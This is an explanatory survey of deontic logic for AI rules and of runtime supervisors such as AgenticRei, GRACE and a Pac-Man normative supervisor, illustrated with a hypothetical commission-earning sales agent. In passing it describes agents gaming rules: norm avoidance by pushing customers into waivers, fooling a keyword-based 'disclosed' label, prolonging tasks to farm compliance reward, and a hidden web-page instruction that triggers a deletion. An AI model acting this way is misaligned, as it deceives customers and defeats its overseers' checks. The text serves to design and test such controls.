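(subliminal(x) ∨ manipulative(x) ∨ deceptive(x)) ∧ (purpose-distort(x) ∨ effect-distort(x)) ∧ impairs(x) ∧ changes-decision(x) ∧ significant-harm(x) → O ¬use(x),

with further formulas for marketing and putting into service. Even this hides choices. "Purposefully" clearly applies to "manipulative", but it may or may not apply to "deceptive". The Future of Privacy Forum says that the ban can apply without any intention to manipulate, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "purposefully". *Recital 29* of the Act adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so the modeller has to decide whether that is an exception or only advice on how to apply the predicates.

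The formula must also be updated when the law changes. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that an amendment published in July 2026 adds two prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December. There are also few official decisions to test a translation against. A year after the original bans took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

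### What the prover takes as given

Suppose i does use subliminal images, and a regulator proves from the original formula that i ought to be prohibited.

| Step | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i uses a subliminal technique | Premise |
| 2 | i's purpose is to distort behaviour | Premise |
| 3 | i causes psychological harm | Premise |
| 4 | i causes harm | Step 3 and the line defining harm |
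| 5 | i ought to be prohibited | Steps 1, 2 and 4 and the formula |

The prover contributes only steps 4 and 5. A company that disputed the case would attack steps 1 to 3, which the software does not check. In the Isabelle file, "subliminal technique" is a symbol defined only in an English comment, which the prover ignores. The proof would be equally valid if the predicate had an unrelated name.

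Even with a definition, it can be hard to tell whether a term applies. Leturc and Bonnet's logic KBE could replace an undefined "manipulative" with a formula about what agent i deliberately brings about and what agent j knows. The regulator would then need evidence for i's list of deliberate effects and for the arrows that represent j's knowledge. The formula would still help by making it clearer what evidence would count.

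### "Unless" and "highly"

Even much simpler rules can contain exceptions and vague words, which Lawniczak and Benzmüller did not test. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) discusses a care robot that must open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it must refuse, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Because logicians disagree about "unless", the paper replaces it with nested conditions: if the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains; otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, it keeps them closed; otherwise, it opens them.

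That version works, but the general method in the same paper is risky. It turns "when c₀ then a₀, unless c₁, in which case a₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". If c₀ is the user's request, the robot opens the curtains whenever the user asks, without checking whether the user is undressed. The example avoids this only because its first condition is "the user is dressed", not the request. A programmer who follows the method has to test for the exceptions first.

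Assadi and Inverardi handle the vague words with fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. In their example, the user assigns 0.4 to a top, 0.5 to trousers or a skirt, and 1 to a dress, and counts as dressed when the total reaches 0.8. A top and trousers total 0.9, while one sock and a hat total 0.23. The algorithm counts equal values once so that extra socks add nothing. But if a user gave tops and trousers 0.5 each, someone wearing both would score 0.5, and the robot would treat them as undressed.

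Degrees help by making such choices visible, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and that choice could decide a case about "significant harm" under the AI Act.

### Translation by language model

Translating rules by hand is slow, so *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) uses a language model for most of the work. Its system processes a university's policies in four stages.

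1. It extracts sentences from the documents. Five documents with 81 pages yield 1,663 sentences.
2. The language model labels each candidate sentence as an obligation, permission, prohibition or none of these. This yields 443 rules.
3. The model rewrites each rule as a first-order formula with one deontic operator.
4. A fixed procedure turns the formula into SHACL, a standard language for stating conditions that a database must meet. An obligation to pay fees, for example, becomes a requirement that each student's record contain at least one payment.

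The model, Mistral 7B, is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. It labelled 86.9% of the rules correctly, but it recognised only 49 of the 75 permissions and labelled 22 as obligations. The researchers also made mistakes and had to correct 12 of their own labels, including two that marked "may not" as a permission. The system produced a well-formed formula for 351 rules, or 79.2%. For the other 92, mostly long or compound sentences, it translated the English directly into SHACL.

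A well-formed formula can still leave out part of the rule, as the paper's own illustrations show.

| Rule | Formula says | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Students must pay tuition fees before each semester | Every student ought to pay a fee | The deadline, and having to pay again |
| Students may live off campus from the second semester | Every student may live off campus | The first-semester restriction |
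| Students must not deface or vandalise library books | No student may deface | The books, and vandalism |

With the first formula, a student who paid once and never again would pass the check. Repeating the run on the same machine produces identical output, but this reproducibility doesn't make the mistake harmless.

Kaewsawee and colleagues also asked whether any of the 443 rules needs more than first-order logic. A program searched all of them for six kinds of higher-order construction, and one author read the 92 that had produced no formula. Neither check found any, so if nothing was missed, the share of rules that need higher-order logic is at most 0.67% at 95% confidence. This doesn't undermine LogiKEy, which uses higher-order logic to describe other logics. But the audit tested only one kind of expressive power. Their system uses standard deontic logic, so it has that logic's trouble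 with contrary-to-duty obligations. It also records 12 cases where one rule overrides another but doesn't reason with them.

The pipeline's accuracy also depends on the domain. On 200 clauses from leases, the score for sorting rules into types fell from 0.81 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect, and the score for permissions was 0.04. Leases often say that a tenant "shall be entitled to" something, and the model treated "shall" as marking an obligation. Errors in matching a new field's vocabulary are easier to fix. For 15 rules from the GDPR, giving the model a list of approved terms raised the number of exact matches from 1 to 11. Automatically retrieving likely terms produced 9, but the difference between 9 and 11 is not significant in so small a sample.

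A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled sentences from the university's policies scored 90.3%, higher than the language model. An organisation with a few hundred labelled rules may therefore not need a language model for the sorting stage. Larger current models would probably do better than Mistral 7B, but they could still leave a deadline out of a formula, so somebody has to compare each formula with its sentence.

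### Words of obligation

Language models also write a growing share of the text that tells people what to do. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counts how often seven expressions, including "must", "should", "have to" and "need to", appear per 10,000 words in writing by people and by models.

| Kind of text | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 25.7 | 7.6 (GPT-4o), 9.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
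| School essays | 52.9 | 25.3 |
| Questions and answers | 29.2 | 21.8 |
| News-style narrative | 13.5 | 9.9 |
| Personal advice and moral judgement | 47.9 and 51.0 | 13.0 to 33.5 (eleven models) |

The gap varies by word. In the news and question-and-answer texts, the models used "have to" less often than people did (1.7 times per 10,000 words against 5.3) but "must" slightly more often (3.4 against 2.5). Hart and colleagues think models have picked up the style of formal prose, which states requirements impersonally.

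These word counts include uses that don't express obligations. In one human story in the study, for example, "must be a witch" expresses a guess about someone. The researchers also didn't ask models to restate rules, so the results don't show that a model would weaken "i must disclose its commission" to "i may wish to disclose". They do give a company a reason to check for this if it lets a model write the staff handbook.

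Neither counting words nor labelling sentences tests deontic inference, the ability to draw the right conclusions from a set of rules. Hart and colleagues cite a finding by Park and colleagues (2025) that the modal expressions in a prompt systematically bias a model's moral judgements. A prover doesn't have this weakness, because someone has already translated "must" and "has to" into the same symbol, O. LogiKEy could supply the answers for a test of deontic inference. A researcher could write hundreds of small rule sets with breaches and exceptions, use Sledgehammer and Nitpick to determine what follows from each, and put the same questions to a language model in several wordings.

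### Learning rules from behaviour

Some rules exist only in people's habits. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, Sulc (2026) tries to recover such rules by learning the obligation arrows from examples. Each arrow gets a strength between 0 and 1 that measures how permissible a next step is.

In a small example, a car is waiting at a red light, and arrows lead to three possible next situations. The arrow for waiting longer has strength 1, the one for driving off once the light is green has 0.9, and the one for driving through on red has 0.6. The rule is that in every permitted next situation, a car facing a red light does not move. An arrow to a situation that breaks the rule limits the rule's truth to 1 minus the arrow's strength, so the rule is true only to degree 0.4. Training reduces the shortfall of 0.6 by weakening the arrow for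 driving through on red to about 0.03 and leaves the other two unchanged.

The main experiment simulates a pedestrian crossing. The hidden norm lets a car enter only when the light is green, no emergency vehicle is present and no pedestrian is closer than 3 metres. The program receives examples of 300 drivers who always obey the norm, along with one written rule that a car must never be on the crossing at the same time as a pedestrian. About 81 of the 216 relevant situations never occur in these examples. The program then evaluates 2,000 new drivers, half of whom break the norm.

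| Method | Violations caught, pedestrian on crossing | Violations caught, pedestrian 1–2 m away | Correct waits wrongly flagged | Law-abiding drivers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only moves seen in the examples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Learn from examples only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Learn, then apply the rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Learn with the rule and axiom D | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

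The second row is alarming because the program learned that green means go, even with a pedestrian on the crossing. It learned this because no driver in the examples faced that situation. The written rule fixes that case, and learning with the rule also has a small effect on cases where pedestrians are standing nearby. Axiom D requires at least one permitted move in every situation. Where the rule forbids entering, the only other move is waiting, so the program learns that waiting is allowed, although no driver waited there in the examples.

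Even the best version misses 71% of the violations with a pedestrian 1 to 2 metres away. It also never learns that a car may wait at a green light when the pedestrian is farther off, because no driver did so. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an action is forbidden or people just don't do it. A company that applied the method to transcripts of its best salespeople would have the same problem, and would first have to decide which of them had obeyed the rules.

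### What a computer can decide

A computer can check a formula in an existing finite model efficiently, in time roughly proportional to the size of the formula multiplied by the size of the model. But the model can be very large, since 30 independent yes-or-no facts already give more than a billion worlds.

Checking whether a formula holds in every model is harder. Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that this problem is PSPACE-complete for several basic modal logics, and the same is true of standard deontic logic, so every known method can take time exponential in the formula's length. Rules about all customers or all AI systems usually need first-order logic, for which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a formula is valid. Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved in 2008 that STIT, a logic of agency, is also undecidable when it includes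 groups and there are three or more agents, so no program can settle every question in it. By contrast, Michael Maher showed in 2001 that a program can work out all the conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory in time proportional to its length, which is one more reason to write sales regulations as defeasible theories.

Higher-order logic is also undecidable, and critics have objected to LogiKEy for this reason. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that an easy problem stays easy after translation. A formula of propositional modal logic translates into the guarded fragment, a part of first-order logic for which a program can always reach an answer, and Isabelle passes it to solvers specialised for such problems. The researchers report that undecidability often didn't hinder their case studies. That seems right for a few articles of a statute, though the failure with agency occurred in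 an example with only two agents.

Proofs are becoming easier to produce because AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks. For software, people often agree on what to prove, such as that a program can't crash with a memory error, but nobody has an equally clear statement of "purposefully manipulative". Sileno and Zurek warn that formalised norms may be incomplete, misinterpreted or out of date, and treat checking them as a separate, ongoing task. Even correct proofs from the formula for Article 5(1)(a) would miss the deceptive sales agent.

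Quick proofs and countermodels can help with that task too. Two people can translate the same article independently, then use Nitpick to search for a case in which their formulas give different verdicts. For the two versions of Article 5(1)(a) above, it could return a system that deceives without subliminal techniques. A lawyer who doesn't know modal logic can then say whether the law bans that system, which shows which formula is wrong.

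## Making a running agent follow the rules

A formula such as "i must disclose its commission" has no effect on agent i until somebody connects it to the software that runs i. Engineers can use the formula in training, check the agent's plans against it, or add a separate component that permits or blocks each action before it reaches the outside world. If the regulator changes the disclosure rule, a company with a separate component only has to edit a file, while a company that relied on training has to retrain i. However, training can change which actions i proposes, while a separate component can only permit or block them.

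### Rules in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. The simplest way to include a rule is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks it, but breaking the rule can still earn more than the penalty takes away.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the reward and the rule separate. They state the rule in a probabilistic version of Horty's STIT logic, which ranks actions by expected value. If commission were the measure of value, agent i would have a duty to do whatever earned the most commission. They therefore treat the rule as the product of a second reward, which nobody has to write down. They then look for the policy that earns the most of the original reward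 while satisfying the rule.

Such a rule might require a probability of at least 0.9 that j learns about the commission before signing. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Find any policy that satisfies the rule.
2. Take one situation and work out, for each action available there, how likely the agent is to satisfy the rule if it takes that action and then follows the current policy.
3. Discard the actions that fall below the required probability.
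4. Of the remaining actions, find the one with the highest expected reward, and change the policy if this is an improvement.
5. Repeat for the other situations until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm stops at a policy that satisfies the rule and that no single change of action can improve without breaking the rule. A better policy may still exist if reaching it takes several changes at once. In a model with four situations, the algorithm found the best policy. In a model with six, where a robot had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.3, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best was worth 78.71. Adding random choices helps, but with a rule about avoiding a hazard, the algorithm still found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

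The proof also seems to have a gap. The rule applies to the whole process from the start, but step 3 checks only the probability from the current situation onwards. Suppose that i has to inform at least 40% of its customers, and that half of them leave before i can say anything. To those who stay, i can disclose the commission prominently, so that all of them notice, or in small print, which half of them notice. Prominent disclosure informs 50% of all customers, so it satisfies the rule. Small print informs half of those who stay, which is above 40%, so it passes step 3 and is then chosen in step 4 because it sells more plans. But it informs only 25% of all customers. The algorithm would avoid this if it recalculated the probability from the start before accepting a change.

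Arguments can also determine the reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an earlier framework, AJAR, in which judging agents use arguments to decide whether the learner acted well according to a particular moral value. The framework converts their judgement into a number and combines it with the reward for the task, so the learner receives a score without the arguments behind it.

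Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, combines this idea with the Jiminy adviser. Pinocchio is the learner, which takes whatever actions earn the most reward, and the advisers represent the stakeholders.

1. The facts of the situation determine which of the stakeholders' arguments are available.
2. The advisers use these arguments to work out whether a norm applies or whether there is a reason to set it aside.
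3. A judge checks whether the learner has violated a norm that applies.
4. The learner adjusts its policy to take account of both its task and the violations.

Alcaraz tests the system on simulated taxis, with norms against speeding and against stopping on the road. The thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data, since writing them all by hand would be slow.

The thesis also identifies norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to make a norm inapplicable instead of obeying it. The sales agent could do this with waivers. If i doesn't have to disclose its commission to businesses that have waived disclosure, it can earn more without breaking any rule by pushing every business customer to sign a waiver. Alcaraz tests ways of preventing this in cases that differ in whether the agent itself defeats the norm and whether it could have reached its goal while fully complying.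 It seems right to consider whether the agent itself defeats the norm, because there is no reason to suspect i if a customer asks for a waiver unprompted.

### Rules in planning

Waldner and colleagues apply their rules while a robot arm plans how to push a cube across a nine-cell grid. The centre cell is off limits unless a sign is green. The arm has to work out the cube's position from a camera image.

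1. A world model, which is a neural network trained to predict the effects of actions, predicts what will happen if the arm makes a certain push.
2. Probes read the cube's position and the colour of the sign from the network's internal activity.
3. A program for defeasible deontic logic works out what the rules require in that situation.
4. The planner discards pushes that it predicts will break a rule, and looks for a plan that brings the cube to its goal.
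5. The arm makes the first push of the plan and then plans again.

The experiment compared this planner with one that ignores the rules and one that penalises each predicted violation. Each planner ran 400 times. The last two columns show scores for the same runs under two interpretations of "keep out of the centre cell".

| Planner | Reached the goal | Whole cube stayed out | Midpoint of the cube stayed out |
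|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Counts violations as a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% | 55.7% |
| Discards violations | 66.2% | 65.5% | 94.8% |

The rules clearly affect what the arm does. The strict planner reaches the goal less often, partly because a violation can turn the sign red, which freezes the arm. But whether the planner looks mediocre or nearly perfect at keeping out of the centre depends on an engineer's choice that a legislator would probably never hear about.

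The strict planner also responds to changes in the rules. When the sign permitted the centre cell, the arm moved the cube there 53.5% of the times it could, compared with 7.4% when the cell was off limits. In another test, the researchers added a rule in the middle of each run and turned the sign back to white. This left the cube in a forbidden cell in 152 of 400 runs, mostly because the change had cancelled an earlier permission. The arm then had a duty to move the cube out, and did so by the next step in 114 of those 152 runs.

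Rules can also restrict an agent's plans for conversation. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) imagine a user who says "Do not share my medical records" and later allows the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions. Their system treats a later, narrower permission as an exception to an earlier ban, while a later, broader ban cancels an earlier permission. If a ban and a permission only partly overlap, the ban applies where they overlap, whichever came first.

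Their dialogue agent, SocialBot, uses these principles when one user asks about another's tastes. It looks up the answer and shares it only if the other user currently permits this. Otherwise, it replies that it can't say. It answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial test dialogues, which covered every combination of conflicting instructions the researchers had defined, but only one kind of act, sharing a preference. SocialBot also treats a duty as only a permission. If Karli says SocialBot must tell her children about her health, it may answer their questions but will never raise the subject. A system like this could stop i from revealing j's data, but it couldn't make i disclose its commission.

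### A separate component

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues present a supervisor that works with an already trained agent. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The "vegan" version of the game forbids eating ghosts.

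1. The game supplies the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and a list of possible moves.
2. A translator turns these into facts and rules. For example, if a ghost that Pac-Man could eat is just to the north, then moving north counts as eating it.
3. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic works out which moves the rules forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those moves from the list.
5. The agent's policy chooses the remaining move with the highest expected score.

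Because the ghosts move at random, the supervisor forbids any move that might lead to eating one. The rule lowers the maximum score from 2,170 to 1,370. In the "vegetarian" version, which forbids eating only the blue ghost, the agent complied fully only after the researchers studied a log of its games and added more rules. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor in answer set programming and tests it over 1,000 games. One of its extra rules stops Pac-Man from standing still when a ghost could walk into it, because Pac-Man would then eat the ghost without moving.

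The same supervisor can also be useful in training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) turns the supervisor's verdicts into penalties, so the agent learns not to propose forbidden moves. The experiment uses a smaller maze with a single ghost.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes AgenticRei, which applies a similar idea to agents that run on language models. AgenticRei intercepts each tool call and each message to another agent.

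1. It reduces the action to three items: who is acting, what they are doing and what they are doing it to.
2. A policy engine looks for rules that apply and answers "permit", "prohibit" or, if it finds no rule or an error occurs, "deny by default".
3. The software runs the action or returns an explanation of the refusal. If the permission carries a duty, such as notifying the head of security after installing a program, the software adds the duty to the result that the agent receives.

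The language model has no part in the decision, so AgenticRei still blocks the deletion if a hidden instruction in a web page tricks the agent into trying to delete a user's record. The rules can refer to general categories, so a ban on reading health information also covers genetic test results if the system's list of categories classes them as health information. The rules can also state which rule has priority and when the agent is free of a duty. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with five example policies. In their prototype, a decision takes less than 10 milliseconds, but the paper has no experiment with a working agent.

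GRACE, from Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, gives moral reasoning a larger role.

1. A Moral Module identifies the morally relevant facts, applies a set of reasons with priorities, and lists the permitted types of action.
2. The original agent, inside a Decision-Making Module, picks a specific action that serves its goal.
3. A Guard checks whether this action belongs to a permitted type and blocks it if not.
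4. A Moral Advisor, such as a human overseer or a committee, reviews what happened. An objection has to include what the agent should have done and why, and the Moral Module can turn this into a new rule.

The paper's example is an AI therapist whose only rules are to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the therapist can't report it and does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects, and the Moral Module adds a rule that the therapist must report foreseeable harm, which takes priority over privacy.

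Another message then adds a request not to intervene. Reporting the danger now conflicts with following the patient's wish, and neither has priority. GRACE permits both actions and leaves the choice to the original agent. This is a serious weakness in the design, because it leaves the hardest moral decision to the component that the other modules are supposed to constrain.

### Tests and guarantees

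The guarantees below are narrower than "the agent follows the rules", and each depends on a condition that the logic can't establish.

| System | Tests | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy improvement | Two models, with four and six situations | The final policy satisfies the rule, and no single change can improve it | The model has the right probabilities, and step 3 checks the rule from the start |
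| π-NoCCHIO | Simulated taxis | No formal guarantee yet | – |
| Robot planner | 400 simulated runs for each planner | The planner discards every push that it predicts will break a rule | The predictions are right |
| SocialBot | 1,536 artificial dialogues | It shares a preference only if it can derive a permission | It has understood what the user said |
| Normative supervisor | Pac-Man | Filtering leaves only moves that comply, or no moves at all | The rules classify each move correctly |
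| AgenticRei | Speed of decisions, and example policies | An action without a permission doesn't run, whatever the language model produces | Every action goes through the component, which describes it correctly |
| GRACE | A worked example and two proof-of-concept programs | The Guard blocks actions that it can't match to a permitted type | The matching is reliable, which may be only a matter of probability |

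The designs meant for language-model agents have the weakest experimental support, although these are the agents that companies now use to talk to customers.

### One order from the sales agent

Suppose the phone company puts a component like AgenticRei between agent i and its tools. Under the company's policy, i may send chat messages. It may place an order if the records show that it has disclosed its commission or that the customer is a business with a waiver. After placing an order, it must send the customer a written summary of the costs within 24 hours. The component refuses any other action.

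1. After a friendly chat, j agrees to buy the premium plan, and i calls the ordering tool.
2. The component describes the call as "agent i, place order, premium contract for j".
3. It finds no record of a disclosure and no waiver, so no permission applies and it refuses.
4. The refusal tells i what is missing. i mentions the commission to j, and the chat software records a disclosure.
5. i calls the tool again. A permission now applies, and the order goes through.
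6. The result that i receives includes the duty to send a summary, and the component starts a 24-hour clock.
7. The log records which rule permitted the order and which version of the policy was in force.

This improves on asking i to behave well, because i can't place the order until there is a record of a disclosure. But the example could still go wrong in several ways.

### Wrong labels

The order depends on a label, "disclosed", that another program attaches to the chat. If that program looks for the word "commission", agent i can get the label by writing "Don't worry about commission", and the policy engine will then reason correctly from a false label.

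Waldner and colleagues measured how much such mistakes matter for their robot. The strict planner kept all the rules in 93% of runs when it used the cube's true position, but in only 64.7% when it had to rely on its own predictions. The average error was 3.1 cm, almost a quarter of a cell, and in the worst 1% of cases it was at least 19 cm, more than a whole cell. Mistakes also triggered duties that didn't apply. The rule about moving the cube out of the centre came into force 129 times, and in 68 of these cases the cube wasn't in the centre.

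When the planner added a safety margin by treating the cube as 4 cm larger than it was, the share of runs without a violation rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the arm also reached its goal more often. A sales agent needs a similar margin. The company could count the commission as undisclosed until j has confirmed the amount on a separate screen. This would sometimes delay an order after the agent had already disclosed the commission properly, but that seems a minor drawback.

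The Pac-Man experiments avoid this problem because the game supplies exact positions. Their results are therefore evidence about the supervisor's reasoning, but provide little evidence about how it would handle input from a camera or a chat.

### No permitted action

When every available action breaks a rule, the normative supervisor picks the "lesser evil", which is the action with the highest score. An action's score is the number of rules it obeys minus the number it violates, so every rule has the same weight. If a company has one rule against deceiving customers and three about the wording of its greetings, a deceptive message with a perfect greeting scores 2, while an honest message that breaks all three greeting rules scores −2. Splitting a rule in two also changes the score, even if what the rule requires stays the same.

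AgenticRei refuses whenever it finds no permission. This is usually sensible for payments or deletions, but a missing permission can also block actions that should be allowed. One of Joshi and colleagues' examples forbids a payments agent from making large payments without treasury approval. As printed, it permits only payments with that approval, so the agent can't make small payments on its own either unless another policy allows them, which was presumably not the intention. The GRACE example has a worse result of the same kind, because doing nothing was the one thing the therapist should not have done.

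Waldner and colleagues instead use a rule to handle a conflict. When the sign is red, one rule requires the cube to be in the centre and another forbids it, so a third rule requires the arm to stop moving. This rule works well for an arm on a table but would be a bad one for a car on a motorway, so the designer has to choose a safe response for each setting in advance.

Giving the most important rule absolute priority doesn't solve the problem either. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out that in a risky environment almost everything an agent does slightly raises the chance of violating the top rule. An agent that gives this rule strict priority will therefore neglect its other duties and its task. If every message that i sends has some small chance of misleading a customer, the policy that best satisfies "never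 mislead" is to say nothing, even about the commission. Neufeld et al. instead let a large improvement on a lesser rule outweigh a tiny loss on a more important one, and found that this improved the agent's overall performance in Pac-Man. Somebody then has to decide how tiny the loss must be. This trade-off is reasonable for risks of misunderstanding, but a company shouldn't apply it to deliberate lies.

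### Deadlines

A filter only checks actions, so it can't prevent i from failing to send a summary. Once the order has gone through, i can let the 24 hours pass without sending it, taking only permitted actions. AgenticRei reliably registers the duty and raises an alarm if i misses the deadline, but it doesn't make i send the summary. Joshi and colleagues are working on a way to prove that an agent has done its duty, such as a signed receipt from the recipient.

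Training can deal with deadlines more directly, because the agent can learn to act in time. The 2026 paper by Neufeld and colleagues describes a violation in temporal logic, where ♢ means "at some point" and p U q means "p holds until q does". If b starts the duty, a fulfils it and t is the deadline, the violation is

♢(b ∧ (¬a U t)).

For the sales agent, the formula is true when i places an order and the summary is still unsent 24 hours later. A small program tracks the formula during training and deducts points when it becomes true.

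Earlier work found that an agent rewarded for compliance can collect more points by prolonging the task, since it counts as complying with a rule even when the rule doesn't apply. The system therefore punishes violations but doesn't reward compliance. Penalties only make violations unattractive, and only in situations like those the agent met in training, so they don't guarantee compliance.

In this case, the company can more simply have the ordering software send the summary itself. The same approach is worth considering for any duty that an ordinary program can perform. A filter can also turn a deadline into a condition by blocking i from opening another chat while a summary is overdue, as long as i can still send the summary.

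### Harm through words

The component in the sales example permits chat messages. It represents "This plan costs £770 in total" and "Most customers choose the premium plan" the same way, as messages from i to j. The second may be a half-truth that leads j to buy the wrong plan. Classifying it would require information on what i believes about the plan, what j will infer and perhaps what i is trying to achieve.

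GRACE's Guard faces the same difficulty. In the therapy example, it checks whether the agent is about to call an emergency number, which is easy. Checking whether a paragraph of advice respects a patient's wishes is much harder, and the paper leaves the method open. SocialBot avoids the problem because it builds its replies from stored facts, so it always has a formal description of what it is about to say, which a language model lacks.

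A company can have a second language model judge each message, but that model's interpretation of a policy can vary too, which is why Joshi and colleagues moved their decisions outside the language model. A judge model could still catch many bad messages, so a company would be wise to use one but shouldn't report the result as a guarantee.

The company can get firmer control by limiting what i's words can achieve. The ordering tool could accept a contract only after j has seen a page that i can't edit, showing the commission, the total cost and a comparison with the basic plan. A filter can check that j has seen this page. Even then, j may believe i's half-truth, but will at least have the relevant figures.

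This works only when the harmful step goes through one of i's tools. If i persuades j to cancel a cheaper contract with another company, j makes the tool call and i has only sent a message.
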